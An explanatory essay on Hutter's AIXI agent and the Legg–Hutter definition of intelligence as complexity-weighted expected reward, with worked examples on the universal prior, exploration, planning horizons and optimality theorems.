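# AIXI and the Legg–Hutter definition of intelligence as expected reward

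## What are agents, rewards and the universal prior?

AIXI is a mathematical description of an agent that predicts with every computable hypothesis at once and takes the action it expects to bring the most reward. Marcus Hutter published it in April 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same construction into a measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence*. Their measure, the Legg–Hutter score, rates an agent by its expected reward across all computable environments, giving simpler environments more weight. AIXI and the score both combine two older theories: sequential decision theory, which finds the best action when the odds are known, and Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which estimates the odds from data.

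### The cycle of action, observation and reward

In this literature, an agent is anything that receives inputs and chooses actions, and the environment is everything the agent interacts with. In each cycle, the agent sends an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that the agent tries to accumulate. Hutter's 2000 paper calls the reward "credit". The history is the record of everything exchanged so far. Formally, an agent is a rule, also called a policy, that takes the history and gives a probability for each possible next action. An environment is a rule that takes the history and gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward. These definitions don't restrict how either one works internally. Legg and Hutter count a person pushing buttons on a keyboard as an agent, and also a program that prints the digits of some number and ignores its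 inputs.

Legg and Hutter use a reward signal because an agent with a built-in goal can be tested only on that goal, and a general theory cannot assume that the agent understands instructions in a language. They take this solution from animal training. A dog always works for treats, but the trainer can give them for any trick. In the same way, the agent always maximizes reward, and the environment determines what earns it. Hutter expected that people would eventually act as part of the environment and decide what counts as good. The arrangement is very flexible, but the agent's aim is to maximize the signal rather than to accomplish the task behind it.

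Legg and Hutter illustrate the cycle with the Two Coins Game. In each cycle, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show before the coins settle. A correct guess wins both coins, a reward of $1, and a wrong guess wins nothing. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and whatever tosses the coins and pays out is the environment.

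With fair coins, the probability of two heads is 1/4, of no heads 1/4, and of exactly one head 1/2, because one head can happen in two ways. The expected value of a guess is the sum of each possible reward multiplied by its probability. Guessing 1 is therefore worth 1/2 × $1 + 1/2 × $0 = $0.50 per cycle, and guessing 0 or 2 is worth $0.25. Over a hundred cycles that comes to about $50 against $25, so the best policy is to guess 1 every time.

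The best guess can change if the coins are biased. If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, the probability of two heads is 0.64, one head 0.32 and no heads 0.04, so the best guess is 2. This guess becomes the best one when each coin's chance of heads passes two thirds. A player can work this out before the first toss if they know the bias, but otherwise they have to learn the bias from the tosses.

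### When the agent knows the probabilities

The coin game is unusually easy because a guess affects only the current cycle. In most problems an action also changes what the agent can do later, so the action with the best immediate reward may be the wrong one. Hutter's example is a run of chess games in which each move is one cycle and the only reward is a 1 for each game won. A program that maximized only the next reward would play terribly, since almost every move earns nothing. Hutter notes that it would still play badly if it received finer-grained rewards based on the pieces on the board.

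Sequential decision theory deals with this by working backwards from the horizon, the last future cycle whose reward the agent takes into account. In the final cycle, the best action is the one with the highest expected reward, and that expected reward is the value of the agent's position. Once the agent knows this value for every history that could lead to the final cycle, it can compare actions in the cycle before by adding each action's immediate reward to the expected value of the position that follows. Suppose two cycles remain. One action gives a reward of 0.3 now and leads to a position with value 0.1. Another gives no reward now and leads, with equal chances, to a position with value 1 or 0. The totals are 0.4 and 0.5, so the second action is better. Repeating this comparison for each earlier cycle, back to the present, gives the best action now and a plan for every possible outcome.

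No other policy has a higher expected reward. This follows almost directly from the procedure, which compares every alternative, and Hutter presents it as standard material. With finitely many actions, observations and cycles, a computer can in principle do the whole calculation, but the number of branches grows fast. In the Two Coins Game, three guesses and three outcomes make nine branches per cycle, and about 3.5 billion after ten cycles.

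All of this assumes that the agent knows the environment's true probabilities from the start, which it usually does not outside games and textbook problems. Hutter complained that the learning methods available in 2000 were ad hoc, worked only in restricted domains, or failed when the number of possible situations became large. He wanted one rule that would work in any environment.

Any finite set of observations fits many hypotheses, which can predict different things about what comes next. Legg and Hutter give the example of 2, 4, 6, 8, the kind of sequence used in intelligence tests. The rule 2k predicts that the next number is 10, but the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and predicts 58. People choose 10 because the first rule is simpler, a preference known as Occam's razor. Building this preference into a calculation requires a list of hypotheses, a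 measure of how simple each one is, and a starting probability (a prior) for each that depends on that measure.

### Programs as hypotheses

Solomonoff's list consists of everything a computer can do. A computer here means a Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It follows a finite set of rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. Despite its simplicity, it can compute exactly the same functions as Python, Lisp and even Conway's Game of Life, as Bédard (2025) points out in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*. Some Turing machines are universal, which means they can run any other machine's program given as input. The theory picks one universal machine, the reference machine, and measures the length of every program on it. This in effect fixes a programming language, and a different choice would change the lengths and therefore the weights below.

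An environment is computable if some program can calculate its probabilities. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, describe the simplest kind as a machine that repeatedly takes in an action and prints a perception. A computable environment can still be unpredictable. No program can print the results of fair coin tosses in advance, but a very short one can assign each result probability 1/2, which is all the definition requires. Legg and Hutter restrict themselves to computable environments partly because many others have no finite description, so nobody could test an agent in them. They add that no evidence available at the time showed the physical universe to be uncomputable. Computability is a reasonable working assumption, and the guarantees below depend on it.

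An object's simplicity is measured by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on the reference machine. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare two thousand-digit numbers. The first is all 9s and can be printed by a one-line loop. The second is random, so the shortest program for it has to contain more or less the whole number. A long object can therefore be simple, but most are not, because there are too few short programs to produce them all. For example, there are 1,024 strings of ten bits but only 255 possible programs shorter than eight bits, so at least 769 of those strings cannot be shortened by more than two bits.

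### The universal prior

Solomonoff's universal prior gives a program of n bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. This weight is the probability of getting that program by flipping a fair coin for each bit, which is 1/8 for a particular three-bit program and 1/32 for a five-bit one. The prior probability of an output is the probability that the reference machine produces it when fed such coin flips.

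If every string of bits counted as a program, the weights would add up to infinity, because there are 2ⁿ strings of length n and each length would contribute a total of 1. Bédard explains that Solomonoff's original version had this flaw. Researchers fixed it in the 1970s by requiring each program to mark its own end, so that no program is the beginning of another. For example, the programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 meet this requirement, and their weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 add up to exactly 1. By Kraft's inequality, the weights in any such set add up to at most 1.

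As an example of how the prior makes predictions, suppose that the data so far are 010101 and that only two programs reproduce them. Program A has three bits and prints 0 next, while program B has five bits and prints 1 next. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Dividing each weight by the total of 5/32 gives a probability of 0.8 that the next symbol is 0 and 0.2 that it is 1. If the next symbol turns out to be 1, program A is ruled out and its weight drops to zero, so program B now has probability 1 even though it is longer. In the full theory, infinitely many other programs would also fit the data and share the weight.

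Hypotheses that assign probabilities lose weight more gradually. Suppose the three-bit hypothesis is that a coin is fair, and the five-bit hypothesis is that it always lands heads. The fair-coin hypothesis starts ahead by 4 to 1. Each head halves that lead, because the fair-coin hypothesis gave it a probability of 1/2 and the always-heads hypothesis gave it 1. The two are level after two heads, one for each extra bit of program, and after five heads the always-heads hypothesis leads by 8 to 1. Program length sets the initial weights, but when the lengths differ only modestly, the data soon outweigh that difference.

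Rathmanner and Hutter argue that the preference for short programs follows from treating all programs alike. Suppose the 32 possible strings of five bits are equally likely inputs. Four of them begin with the three-bit program A, which ignores the remaining bits, and only one is the five-bit program B, so A is four times as likely as B even though no one favored it. But the argument still depends on a choice, because it assumes that equal treatment means fair coin flips on this particular machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects outright to Occam's razor as the basis of the Legg–Hutter score, though it is otherwise sympathetic to measuring performance over a wide range of environments.

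The universal prior is technically a semimeasure, meaning that its probabilities can add up to less than 1. Some programs print the data seen so far and then halt, or run forever without printing more, so their weight counts toward neither 0 nor 1 as the next symbol. If the example also included a four-bit program that prints 010101 and halts, the weights would be 4/32, 1/32 and 2/32. The next symbol would then be 0 with probability 4/7 and 1 with probability 1/7, with the remaining 2/7 assigned to neither symbol.

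### What Solomonoff's result guarantees

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that predictions from this prior converge to the true probabilities for any computable source. To see why in a simple case, suppose the source is a program that prints a fixed sequence, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest such program. That program has weight 2⁻ᴷ and its output always matches the data, so the prior probability of the sequence never falls below 2⁻ᴷ, however long the sequence gets. But that probability is also the product of all the one-step predictions, and it would shrink towards zero if the predictor kept giving the correct next symbol a probability well below 1. The probabilities given to incorrect symbols therefore add up, over the infinite sequence, to at most K × ln 2, or about 0.69 K. If K is 1,000, the total is at most about 693. Rathmanner and Hutter give every 74th digit of π as an example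 of a pattern that the predictor would eventually find but a person almost certainly would not.

For random sources, the corresponding result limits the total squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities, again in proportion to the complexity of the source. A player of the Two Coins Game who predicted this way would learn the right odds for any computable bias, without knowing at first that the game involved coins.

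The guarantee caps the total error but doesn't limit how late errors can occur. A source that prints a million zeros and then changes its pattern will cause new errors, and the cap allows many errors if the source is complex. More important for AIXI, the theorem applies to a predictor whose predictions don't affect what happens next, whereas an agent's actions do, and the agent sees the results only of the actions it tries. Hutter recognized that games and other active problems don't reduce to passive prediction. He proposed replacing the unknown true probabilities with a version of the universal prior that allows for actions, and the AIXI equation expresses this proposal.

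### Why no computer can calculate the prior

Finding the Kolmogorov complexity of a string requires checking whether any shorter program prints it. One can run the candidates, but some may still be running after any given time, and Turing showed that no general method can determine which of them will ever stop. Suppose a program H could. Then one could write a program D that takes any program's code, uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own code, and then loops forever if it does and stops if it doesn't. Given its own code, D would stop exactly if it did not stop, so H cannot exist. A computer can therefore approach the universal prior only from below, by adding the weight of each program as its output appears, and it can never determine how much weight is still missing.

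No formula can give a predictor that a computer can run and that succeeds on every computable sequence, because any such predictor can be used to build a sequence that defeats it. Each bit of that sequence is whichever one the predictor gives a lower probability. A computer can generate the sequence by running the predictor, so the sequence is computable. Yet the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half, so its errors add up without limit.

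Solomonoff did not regard this as fatal, and in 1997 he called his method a "gold standard" for inductive systems. Rathmanner and Hutter defend that view by comparing the method to chess, where searching every line to the end of the game would give perfect play. No machine can complete that search, but Deep Blue, which searched a small part of the tree, beat the world champion in 1997. The comparison is fair with regard to usefulness, but it understates the gap between the ideal and what a machine can do. The chess search is finite, so a large enough computer could finish it, whereas no computer could finish calculating the universal prior.

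## How does AIXI choose its actions?

In his April 2000 paper, Hutter held that one can formulate "most, if not all known facets of intelligence" as "maximizing some utility function", meaning a function that gives each outcome a number for how good it is. The facets of intelligence include creativity, pattern recognition, learning, deduction and language, and a formal definition covering all of them had seemed difficult. He concluded that a theory of intelligence needs to deal only with agents that pursue goals. The people who build such an agent usually know neither the right utility function nor the environment in advance, so he designed his model to handle both unknowns.

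Hutter supported the premise with examples rather than a proof. He restated sequence prediction, games, function minimization and learning from labeled examples as problems of collecting reward. The examples show that the framework is broad, but they are weaker evidence that reward captures what makes behavior intelligent, because almost any behavior maximizes some function chosen afterwards to fit it. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) still listed creativity and logical reasoning among the abilities that AIXI should show but that nobody had yet derived from its definition.

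### From a known environment to an unknown one

Hutter used μ for the environment's true probabilities and AIμ for the agent that knows them. AIμ finds its best action by working backwards from the horizon, as in the two-cycle example above. If μ describes a perfect chess opponent, this procedure becomes minimax search, in which a player assumes the best reply to every move. It exploits the opponent's mistakes if μ describes an opponent who makes them.

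Decision theory often describes the world as a set of states that the agent visits again and again. AIμ uses the whole history instead, so no situation occurs twice. Hutter had in mind an agent that exchanges about 65,000 bits with its environment in each cycle, enough for a small camera image, and lives for about four billion cycles. Such an agent would see only a tiny fraction of the possible images, so it could not learn by trying every action in every situation and would have to generalize.

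AIμ is standard decision theory. Hutter's contribution was to replace μ with ξ, the version of the universal prior that allows for actions. Each hypothesis is now a program that reads the agent's actions and, after each one, prints an observation and a reward (together, a percept). Program lengths set the weights as before. The prior gives probabilities only to percepts, because the agent chooses the actions. Hutter named the agent AIξ and told readers in a footnote to write it AIXI, without Greek letters. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) made AIXI the usual name.

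The replacement handles the unknown goal as well as the unknown environment. The programs print rewards along with observations, so the rule that turns behavior into reward is another unknown feature of the environment, as Hutter explained in *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments*. In the Two Coins Game, for example, programs that reward wrong guesses would soon print rewards that differ from those the player received.

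These programs are deterministic, but a collection of them can represent chance. For example, 1,024 programs might all contain the rules of a coin-tossing game and differ only in a stored list of ten tosses, with one program for each possible list. The lists are equally long, so the programs have equal weights. Half of them predict heads on the first toss. Whatever the result, half of the programs that predicted it correctly predict heads on the next toss, and so on. The collection therefore gives heads a probability of 1/2 on each toss, as a fair coin does.

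### The AIXI equation

Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, wrote the whole model in one line. In cycle k, an agent that counts rewards up to cycle m takes the action

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards, each numbered by cycle, and ℓ(q) is the length of program q in bits. The parentheses after each max and Σ show what it ranges over. The last sum covers only the programs that print exactly the percepts o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ when the reference machine runs them on the actions a₁ to aₘ.

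The equation is easiest to read from the right. The agent's actual history fixes everything before cycle k, and an imagined future specifies an action and a percept for every cycle from k to m. The last sum adds up the weights of all the programs that would produce this history and this future. This sum measures how probable the imagined percepts are if the agent takes the imagined actions. The weights don't add up to 1, since many programs have already failed to match the history, but dividing them all by the same total would not change which action is best.

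Next, the equation adds up the rewards in the imagined future, shown in square brackets, and multiplies the total by the weight. The remaining steps work backwards from cycle m. For each possible last action, the sum over oₘrₘ averages over the percepts that could follow it, and the max selects the action with the best average. The same two operations then apply to cycle m − 1, and so on back to the present. The "arg max" at the front returns the best action, not its value. The agent performs that action, receives a real percept and repeats the calculation.

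A program that contradicts the history drops out of the last sum permanently. Hutter described this elimination as the way AIXI learns, and AIXI has no separate learning procedure. Once someone has chosen the reference machine, the possible actions and percepts, and m, the equation determines every action, except when actions tie. No computer can evaluate the equation, because the last sum is a form of the universal prior, which is incomputable, so Hutter devised a computable variant, AIXItl.

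### When does AIXI explore?

Suppose that only two programs are consistent with the history, one three bits long and the other five, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 as in the earlier prediction example. The agent can take action A, which gives a reward of 0.6 under both programs, or action B, which gives a reward of 0 under the three-bit program and 1 under the five-bit program.

If only one cycle remains, A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so AIXI takes A. If two cycles remain, B has a further benefit, because its reward reveals which program is right. If B gives 1, AIXI can take it again for a total of 2. If B gives 0, AIXI can switch to A for a total of 0.6. The average is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.88, which is still below the 1.2 from taking A twice. An agent that had to fix both actions beforehand could expect at most 0.8 by starting with B. The extra 0.08 comes from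 choosing the second action after seeing the first reward, and the equation includes it because the maxima alternate with the sums.

The same reasoning works for m cycles. With probability 0.2, B gives a reward of 1 every time, for a total of m. With probability 0.8, B gives nothing in the first cycle, and A then gives 0.6 in each of the other m − 1 cycles. Trying B first therefore has an expected total reward of 0.2m + 0.8 × 0.6(m − 1) = 0.68m − 0.48, compared with 0.6m for always taking A. The difference is 0.08m − 0.48, so trying B first is better when m exceeds 6.

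| Cycles remaining | Always A | B first, then whichever is better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| 7 | 4.20 | 4.28 |
| 100 | 60.00 | 67.52 |

AIXI therefore explores without being instructed to, but only when it expects to gain reward by exploring. As a result, it may never learn the truth about its environment. Suppose the agent always plans five cycles ahead. It takes A, which gives a reward of 0.6 under both programs, so the probabilities stay at 0.8 and 0.2. It faces the same choice in the next cycle and takes A again. If the five-bit program is the true one, the agent gets 0.4 less reward than it could in every cycle and never receives evidence of its mistake.

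The required horizon also depends on the prior. If the longer program had 13 bits, the odds against it would be 1,024 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, and the threshold would rise from 6 cycles to 1,536. Each extra bit doubles the odds against the program and therefore the threshold, so AIXI tests a promising but complicated hypothesis only if it has a very long time to benefit from the answer.

A longer horizon doesn't help if the test could do permanent damage. If B, under the three-bit program, instead ended all reward forever, trying B would be worth 0.2m against 0.6m, and AIXI would avoid it at every horizon. This is sensible given the probabilities, even though the agent may be passing up a reward of 1 per cycle. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, suggested that a large enough horizon or a general enough prior would remove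 most, if not all, problems of balancing exploration against the use of existing knowledge. That seems right for tests that lose only a few cycles of reward, but it does not hold for irreversible ones.

### How far ahead should the agent look?

Hutter regarded the horizon as the only significant arbitrary choice in the model. If the designers know how long the agent will run, they can set m to its last cycle. Usually they don't know, because people tend to keep a system running longer if it works well.

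A common alternative is to discount future rewards, multiplying them by a number γ below 1 for each cycle of delay. The total reward is then finite even if the agent never stops. In the two-action example, trying B first is worthwhile if γ is greater than 5/6. This is the same threshold as before, because the discount factors for all cycles add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 6 when γ is 5/6. Hutter objected that any such discount brings back an arbitrary time scale, and in this example choosing γ does amount to choosing m.

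Hutter also considered a horizon that grows in proportion to the agent's age. He remarked that people aged k years seldom plan more than about the next k years. An agent whose horizon equals its age would begin the two-action example with A and try B in cycle 7. Hutter thought this rule might be enough for all practical purposes, but he disliked building a limit on foresight into the theory from the start. In 2003, he preferred to weight the reward in cycle k by 2 to the power −K(k), where K(k) is the Kolmogorov complexity of k. Some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, so some very distant rewards keep a substantial weight, and the effective horizon grows faster than any computable function.

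Removing the horizon altogether is worse, because two policies may both collect infinite reward and then can't be ranked by their totals. Averaging the reward per cycle avoids the infinite totals, but an average over infinitely many cycles does not depend on any finite stretch of them, so an agent could waste its first million cycles without lowering its average.

In a further example, headed "Immortal agents are lazy", Hutter described an agent that receives no reward on a working day and a reward of 1 on each day of holiday. Working for s consecutive days entitles it to s² days off. If it lives for 42 days, its best plan is to work for 6 days and rest for 36, for a total reward of 36. Alternating two days of work with four days off would give only 28. The longer the agent lives, the longer it should work before resting. As its lifetime grows without limit, so does the time before its first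 holiday, and an agent with an infinite horizon works forever and receives no reward. AIμ behaves the same way, even though it knows the environment.

A distant horizon also makes it harder for the agent to predict accurately. In 2000, Hutter showed that its predictions become accurate for a limited number of cycles ahead, once its history is much longer than that number. An agent that plans to the end of its life meets this condition only late in its life, when few cycles remain. By 2009, Hutter had reported convergence even for unlimited horizons, but warned that it can be slow.

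He left open whether the horizon matters much. It might not, as long as it is huge and easy to describe, such as 2 to the power 2¹⁶, or it might be a central problem for any agent that plans. The holiday example favors the second view, at least for environments where the right time to stop investing depends on how much time is left.

### What did Hutter prove about AIXI?

AIXI picks the action with the highest expected reward under the universal prior, so by construction no agent has a higher expected reward under that prior. Hutter also used this expectation to define an order of intelligence, in which one agent is at least as intelligent as another if its expected reward is at least as high after every possible history. AIXI comes first in this order by definition. Hutter believed that the order ranked intelligence reliably, but he acknowledged that he had not proved it.

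An agent that maximizes expected reward can still do badly in the environment it actually faces. With seven cycles left in the two-action example, AIXI tries B first, and if the three-bit program is true, it collects 3.6 instead of the 4.2 it would have earned from A. Hutter's "heaven and hell" example shows that no agent can avoid this kind of loss in every environment. The agent's first action is 0 or 1. In one environment, 1 leads to a reward in every later cycle and 0 leads to no reward ever again. In the other, the results are reversed. The agent must act before it can find out which environment it is in, so either choice earns it nothing in one of them.

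Slow learning can be unavoidable even when no mistake is irreversible. In another of Hutter's examples, only one action out of a large number N ever earns a reward. Any agent that doesn't know which one may fail N − 1 times before finding it. If each action is a string of 30 bits, that is about a billion failures, although the environment can be described in only about 30 bits plus a constant. So there is no general limit on an agent's failures that is proportional to the environment's complexity, as Solomonoff's limit is.

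Hutter proved that part of Solomonoff's result also holds for AIXI. The agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities along the history it experiences, and the total squared error has a similar upper bound. But choosing an action also requires predictions about the alternatives. Hutter pointed out in December 2000 that the theorem doesn't cover actions the agent never takes, so it doesn't guarantee that AIXI's choices approach those of AIμ. In the two-action example, the agent that always takes A predicts its rewards perfectly but remains wrong about B.

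Hutter also proved a limit on the agent's errors in one narrow setting, where it predicts a computable sequence of bits, earns 1 for each correct bit and looks only one cycle ahead. If the shortest program for the sequence has K bits, the agent makes at most about 2ᴷ errors, because each error eliminates at least one program shorter than about K bits, and there are only about 2ᴷ of those. Leaving constants aside, this allows about a million errors for K = 20, while Solomonoff's own predictor would make fewer than 30. Hutter suspected that AIXI does nearly as well, but in 2012 he still described the rigorous results on AIXI as a predictor as weak and limited.

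In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter proved that any agent that maximizes its expected reward over a weighted mixture of environments is Pareto optimal. This means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This follows because an agent's expected reward under the mixture is the weighted average of its expected rewards in the separate environments. A policy that did at least as well everywhere and better somewhere would have a higher average, but the agent already has the highest average possible.

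In the two-action example with seven cycles, trying B first earns 3.6 under the three-bit program and 7 under the five-bit program. Always taking B earns 0 and 7, so it is not Pareto optimal. Always taking A earns 4.2 under both programs and is also Pareto optimal, because no policy earns more than 4.2 under the three-bit program. Pareto optimality excludes some poor policies but does not identify the one AIXI follows. Later results showed that it excludes even less when the mixture contains every computable environment.

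Hutter added a more demanding version, in which no policy can gain more than it loses when the environments are weighted by their probabilities. Switching from B first to always taking A gains 0.6 under the three-bit program and loses 2.8 under the five-bit program, which after weighting is a gain of 0.48 and a loss of 0.56. This condition restates that AIXI maximizes the weighted average, so only people who already accept the weights will find it persuasive.

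The other result from 2002 is about long-run performance. A policy is self-optimizing for a set of environments if, in each of them, its average reward per cycle approaches the best average that an agent that knew the environment could achieve. Hutter proved that if some policy is self-optimizing for a set, the agent that uses a mixture over that set is too. Such a policy exists for the set of ergodic Markov decision processes. In these environments, the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the agent can recover from any mistake because it can eventually reach every state from any other.

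This is the most informative of the optimality theorems, because it compares the agent with one that knows the true environment. It doesn't apply to AIXI itself, because AIXI's mixture includes both heaven-and-hell environments, and no policy is self-optimizing for a set that contains them. In 2003, Hutter concluded that no universal agent, including AIXI, can be self-optimizing in general, and in his later summaries he attributes the property only to "a variant" of AIXI.

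Hutter called an agent universally optimal if it can solve any solvable problem and learn any learnable task, and if no program could learn in significantly fewer cycles. His main claim was that "We expect AIξ to be universally optimal." His reasons were that AIμ is optimal, that ξ converges to μ, and that Solomonoff's method is so hard to beat at prediction. He had no proof, and in a two-page summary he called the claim a conjecture. He also claimed, again without proof, that the share of AIXI's decisions that are wrong would fall to zero in every problem "of relevance". He added that qualification because he could not rule out strange environments in which the claim fails. A wrong first move in heaven and hell counts as only one wrong decision, however much reward the agent loses because of it.

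Hutter also suggested that AIXI could be regarded as optimal by construction, without such a proof. He compared it to the standard Bayesian treatment of a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown odds, which assumes a prior over the odds and calculates the strategy with the highest expected winnings. Many people accept that strategy as optimal. The comparison is fair, but it makes the case for AIXI only as convincing as its prior. If AIXI is optimal by construction, theorems relating it to AIμ would measure how much an agent loses by not knowing the environment.

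In 2009, Hutter conceded that "a convincing notion of optimality is still lacking" for AIXI. The known criteria were either weaker than one would like or too strong for any agent to satisfy. But in 2012 he wrote that AIXI could learn any learnable task, and probably better than any other unbiased agent. If the horizon is short, the agent that never tries B is a small counterexample to the first claim, since it could have learned B's reward by trying it once.

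## How do Legg and Hutter define intelligence?

Hutter's order of intelligence from 2000 ranks agents without giving them scores. It leaves many pairs unranked, because one agent's expected reward may be higher than another's after some histories and lower after others. In 2007, Legg and Hutter started instead from what psychologists mean by intelligence. They reduced a collection of definitions to one sentence and expressed each part of it mathematically.

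### From ten definitions to one sentence

Their paper quotes ten definitions by psychologists. Dearborn described intelligence as the capacity to learn or profit by experience, Bingham as the ability to solve new problems, and Sternberg as skill in achieving whatever a person wants in life. Legg and Hutter found that in all ten, an individual interacts with something external, can succeed or fail at some goal, and has to learn because it doesn't fully know the situation in advance. They concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

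The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since Legg and Hutter picked these ten for taking a similar view. They separately discuss other definitions, such as a statement signed by 52 experts that lists reasoning, planning, abstract thinking and quick learning. Legg and Hutter reply that intelligence is the effect of such abilities. An agent without them would fail in many environments, and one that succeeded by other means would be just as intelligent. This position is reasonable, but it means that only results count, which several of the objections below dispute.

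Woodrow defined intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity," which raises the question of whether a child who learns fast but knows little is as intelligent as an adult. Legg and Hutter point out that someone may solve a problem at once only because of experience, or solve it eventually just by trying everything. They wanted a measure on which faster learners score higher.

### Why the environment sets the goal

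Legg and Hutter give every agent a goal through the reward signal. They argue that even if an agent could be intelligent without a goal, nobody could observe that intelligence and it would have no practical consequences. A complete description of an environment therefore includes the goal, so each environment can serve as a test. The environment also includes the agent's body. In a robot, for example, the agent is only whatever chooses the actions, and the robot's strength is part of the environment.

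This arrangement has a drawback that Legg and Hutter knew from research on animals. A subject that learns its goal only through rewards has to discover the task as well as solve it, and a poor result doesn't show which part it failed at. Someone who has read the rules of chess faces a different problem from someone who has to infer them from wins and losses. Under the formal definition, the agent faces the second problem, unless its observations include the rules and it can read them.

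### How much is a run of rewards worth?

To score an agent in one environment, Legg and Hutter had to compare early and late rewards. In their example, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle. Another explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2 per cycle, and then earns 1 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent has earned 90 and the second has earned 36, but the second has the higher total after cycle 640.

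Discounting would settle the comparison, but choosing the discount factor γ means choosing a horizon, which is about 20 cycles if γ is 0.95. Legg and Hutter note that a horizon of 5 cycles is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess, and that for every horizon some task needs a longer one. They wanted a single definition of intelligence, not a different one for each γ.

They solved this by allowing only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, however long the agent runs. One such environment might give a reward of up to 1/2 in the first cycle, up to 1/4 in the second, and so on. Another might give no reward for a million cycles and then a reward of 1. The agent's value in an environment is its expected total reward, which lies between 0 and 1.

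The cap excludes some natural cases. The Two Coins Game, played forever for $1 a guess, exceeds it and would need shrinking prizes or a final round. The cap also doesn't remove the choice between early and late reward. Each environment now has its own reward schedule, and the balance between the two in the overall score depends on which schedules have short programs.

### The formula

The score of an agent π is

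Υ(π) = Σ(μ) 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here μ ranges over all computable environments whose rewards add up to at most 1, K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ in bits, and V(π, μ) is the agent's value in μ. Υ is the Greek capital upsilon. The weights also add up to at most 1, so every score lies between 0 and 1.

The formula must include many environments because one is not enough to measure intelligence, as *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) proves for deterministic agents and environments. In a deterministic environment, an agent that replays a memorized list of actions can match the reward of any other deterministic agent, but it may fail in every other environment. Even among computable environments, there are infinitely many, and equal weights would add up to infinity, so some environments have to count more than others.

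Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they want the score to favor agents that use Occam's razor. An agent that bets on simple hypotheses does better on average only if simple environments carry more weight. People often think of intelligence as the ability to deal with complexity, which might suggest giving the most weight to complex or difficult environments, but Legg and Hutter distinguish complexity from difficulty. They imagine an environment with a rich set of relationships between actions and observations that always gives the maximum reward, whatever the agent does, so it is complex but very easy. In their view, a problem is difficult if even its simplest good solution is complex. They weight by the simplicity of the environment rather than of the solution because Occam's razor concerns hypotheses about the environment, not strategies for getting reward.

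Another of their examples shows why they cared about this. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" If you say yes, you get the note; otherwise the questioner keeps it. After a dozen rounds, the sensible answer is clearly yes. But anyone who says yes in round 13 gets shot. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no in that round and survive. Legg and Hutter still regard yes as the more intelligent answer.

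This verdict follows from the weights. If each note is worth a reward of 0.05, a player who always says yes earns 1 in an ordinary game without the gun and 0.6 in the game with the gun. A player who says no only in round 13 earns 0.95 in both. A program for the game with the gun has to specify the exception in round 13. If that takes six extra bits, this game has 1/64 of the ordinary game's weight, so the second player's advantage of 0.35 counts as only about 0.005, which is less than the 0.05 that player loses in the ordinary game. Always saying yes scores higher whenever the exception takes at least three extra bits. This calculation counts death only as the loss of the remaining notes.

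### A worked example with two environments

Suppose that only two environments exist, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32.

| | Value in the 3-bit environment | Value in the 5-bit environment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.116 |
| Agent 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.091 |

Agent 1 scores 0.9/8 + 0.1/32, or about 0.116, and Agent 2 scores 0.5/8 + 0.9/32, or about 0.091. A plain average of their rewards would put Agent 2 ahead, 0.7 to 0.5. Agent 1 scores higher because reward in the simpler environment counts four times as much as reward in the more complex one, so its lead of 0.4 in the simpler environment outweighs its deficit of 0.8 in the other. If the complexities differed by only one bit, the two agents would tie.

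In the full formula, an environment of 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Success at any one complicated task therefore adds almost nothing to the score. To score well, an agent needs a general method that works in many environments, especially simple ones.

### How does the score rank agents?

Legg and Hutter checked the formula against a series of agents, arguing from its form without calculating any scores. An agent that acts at random scores near the bottom. It gets some reward, since some environments give reward whatever the agent does, but it misses even the simplest patterns. The chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low, because it can only play chess, which is a single environment with a small weight. Legg and Hutter remark that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

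They rank a very basic learner above both. It keeps a table of the average reward that followed each action after each observation. 90% of the time, it takes the action with the highest average for the current observation, and otherwise it takes a random action. Nearly every environment contains some regularity this agent can use.

One of two small environments that show what the basic learner lacks gives a reward of 2⁻ᵏ in cycle k if the agent's action differs from its previous one, and no reward otherwise. The best policy is to alternate actions. An agent cannot learn this from a table that leaves out its own last action, but it can from one that covers the last two cycles.

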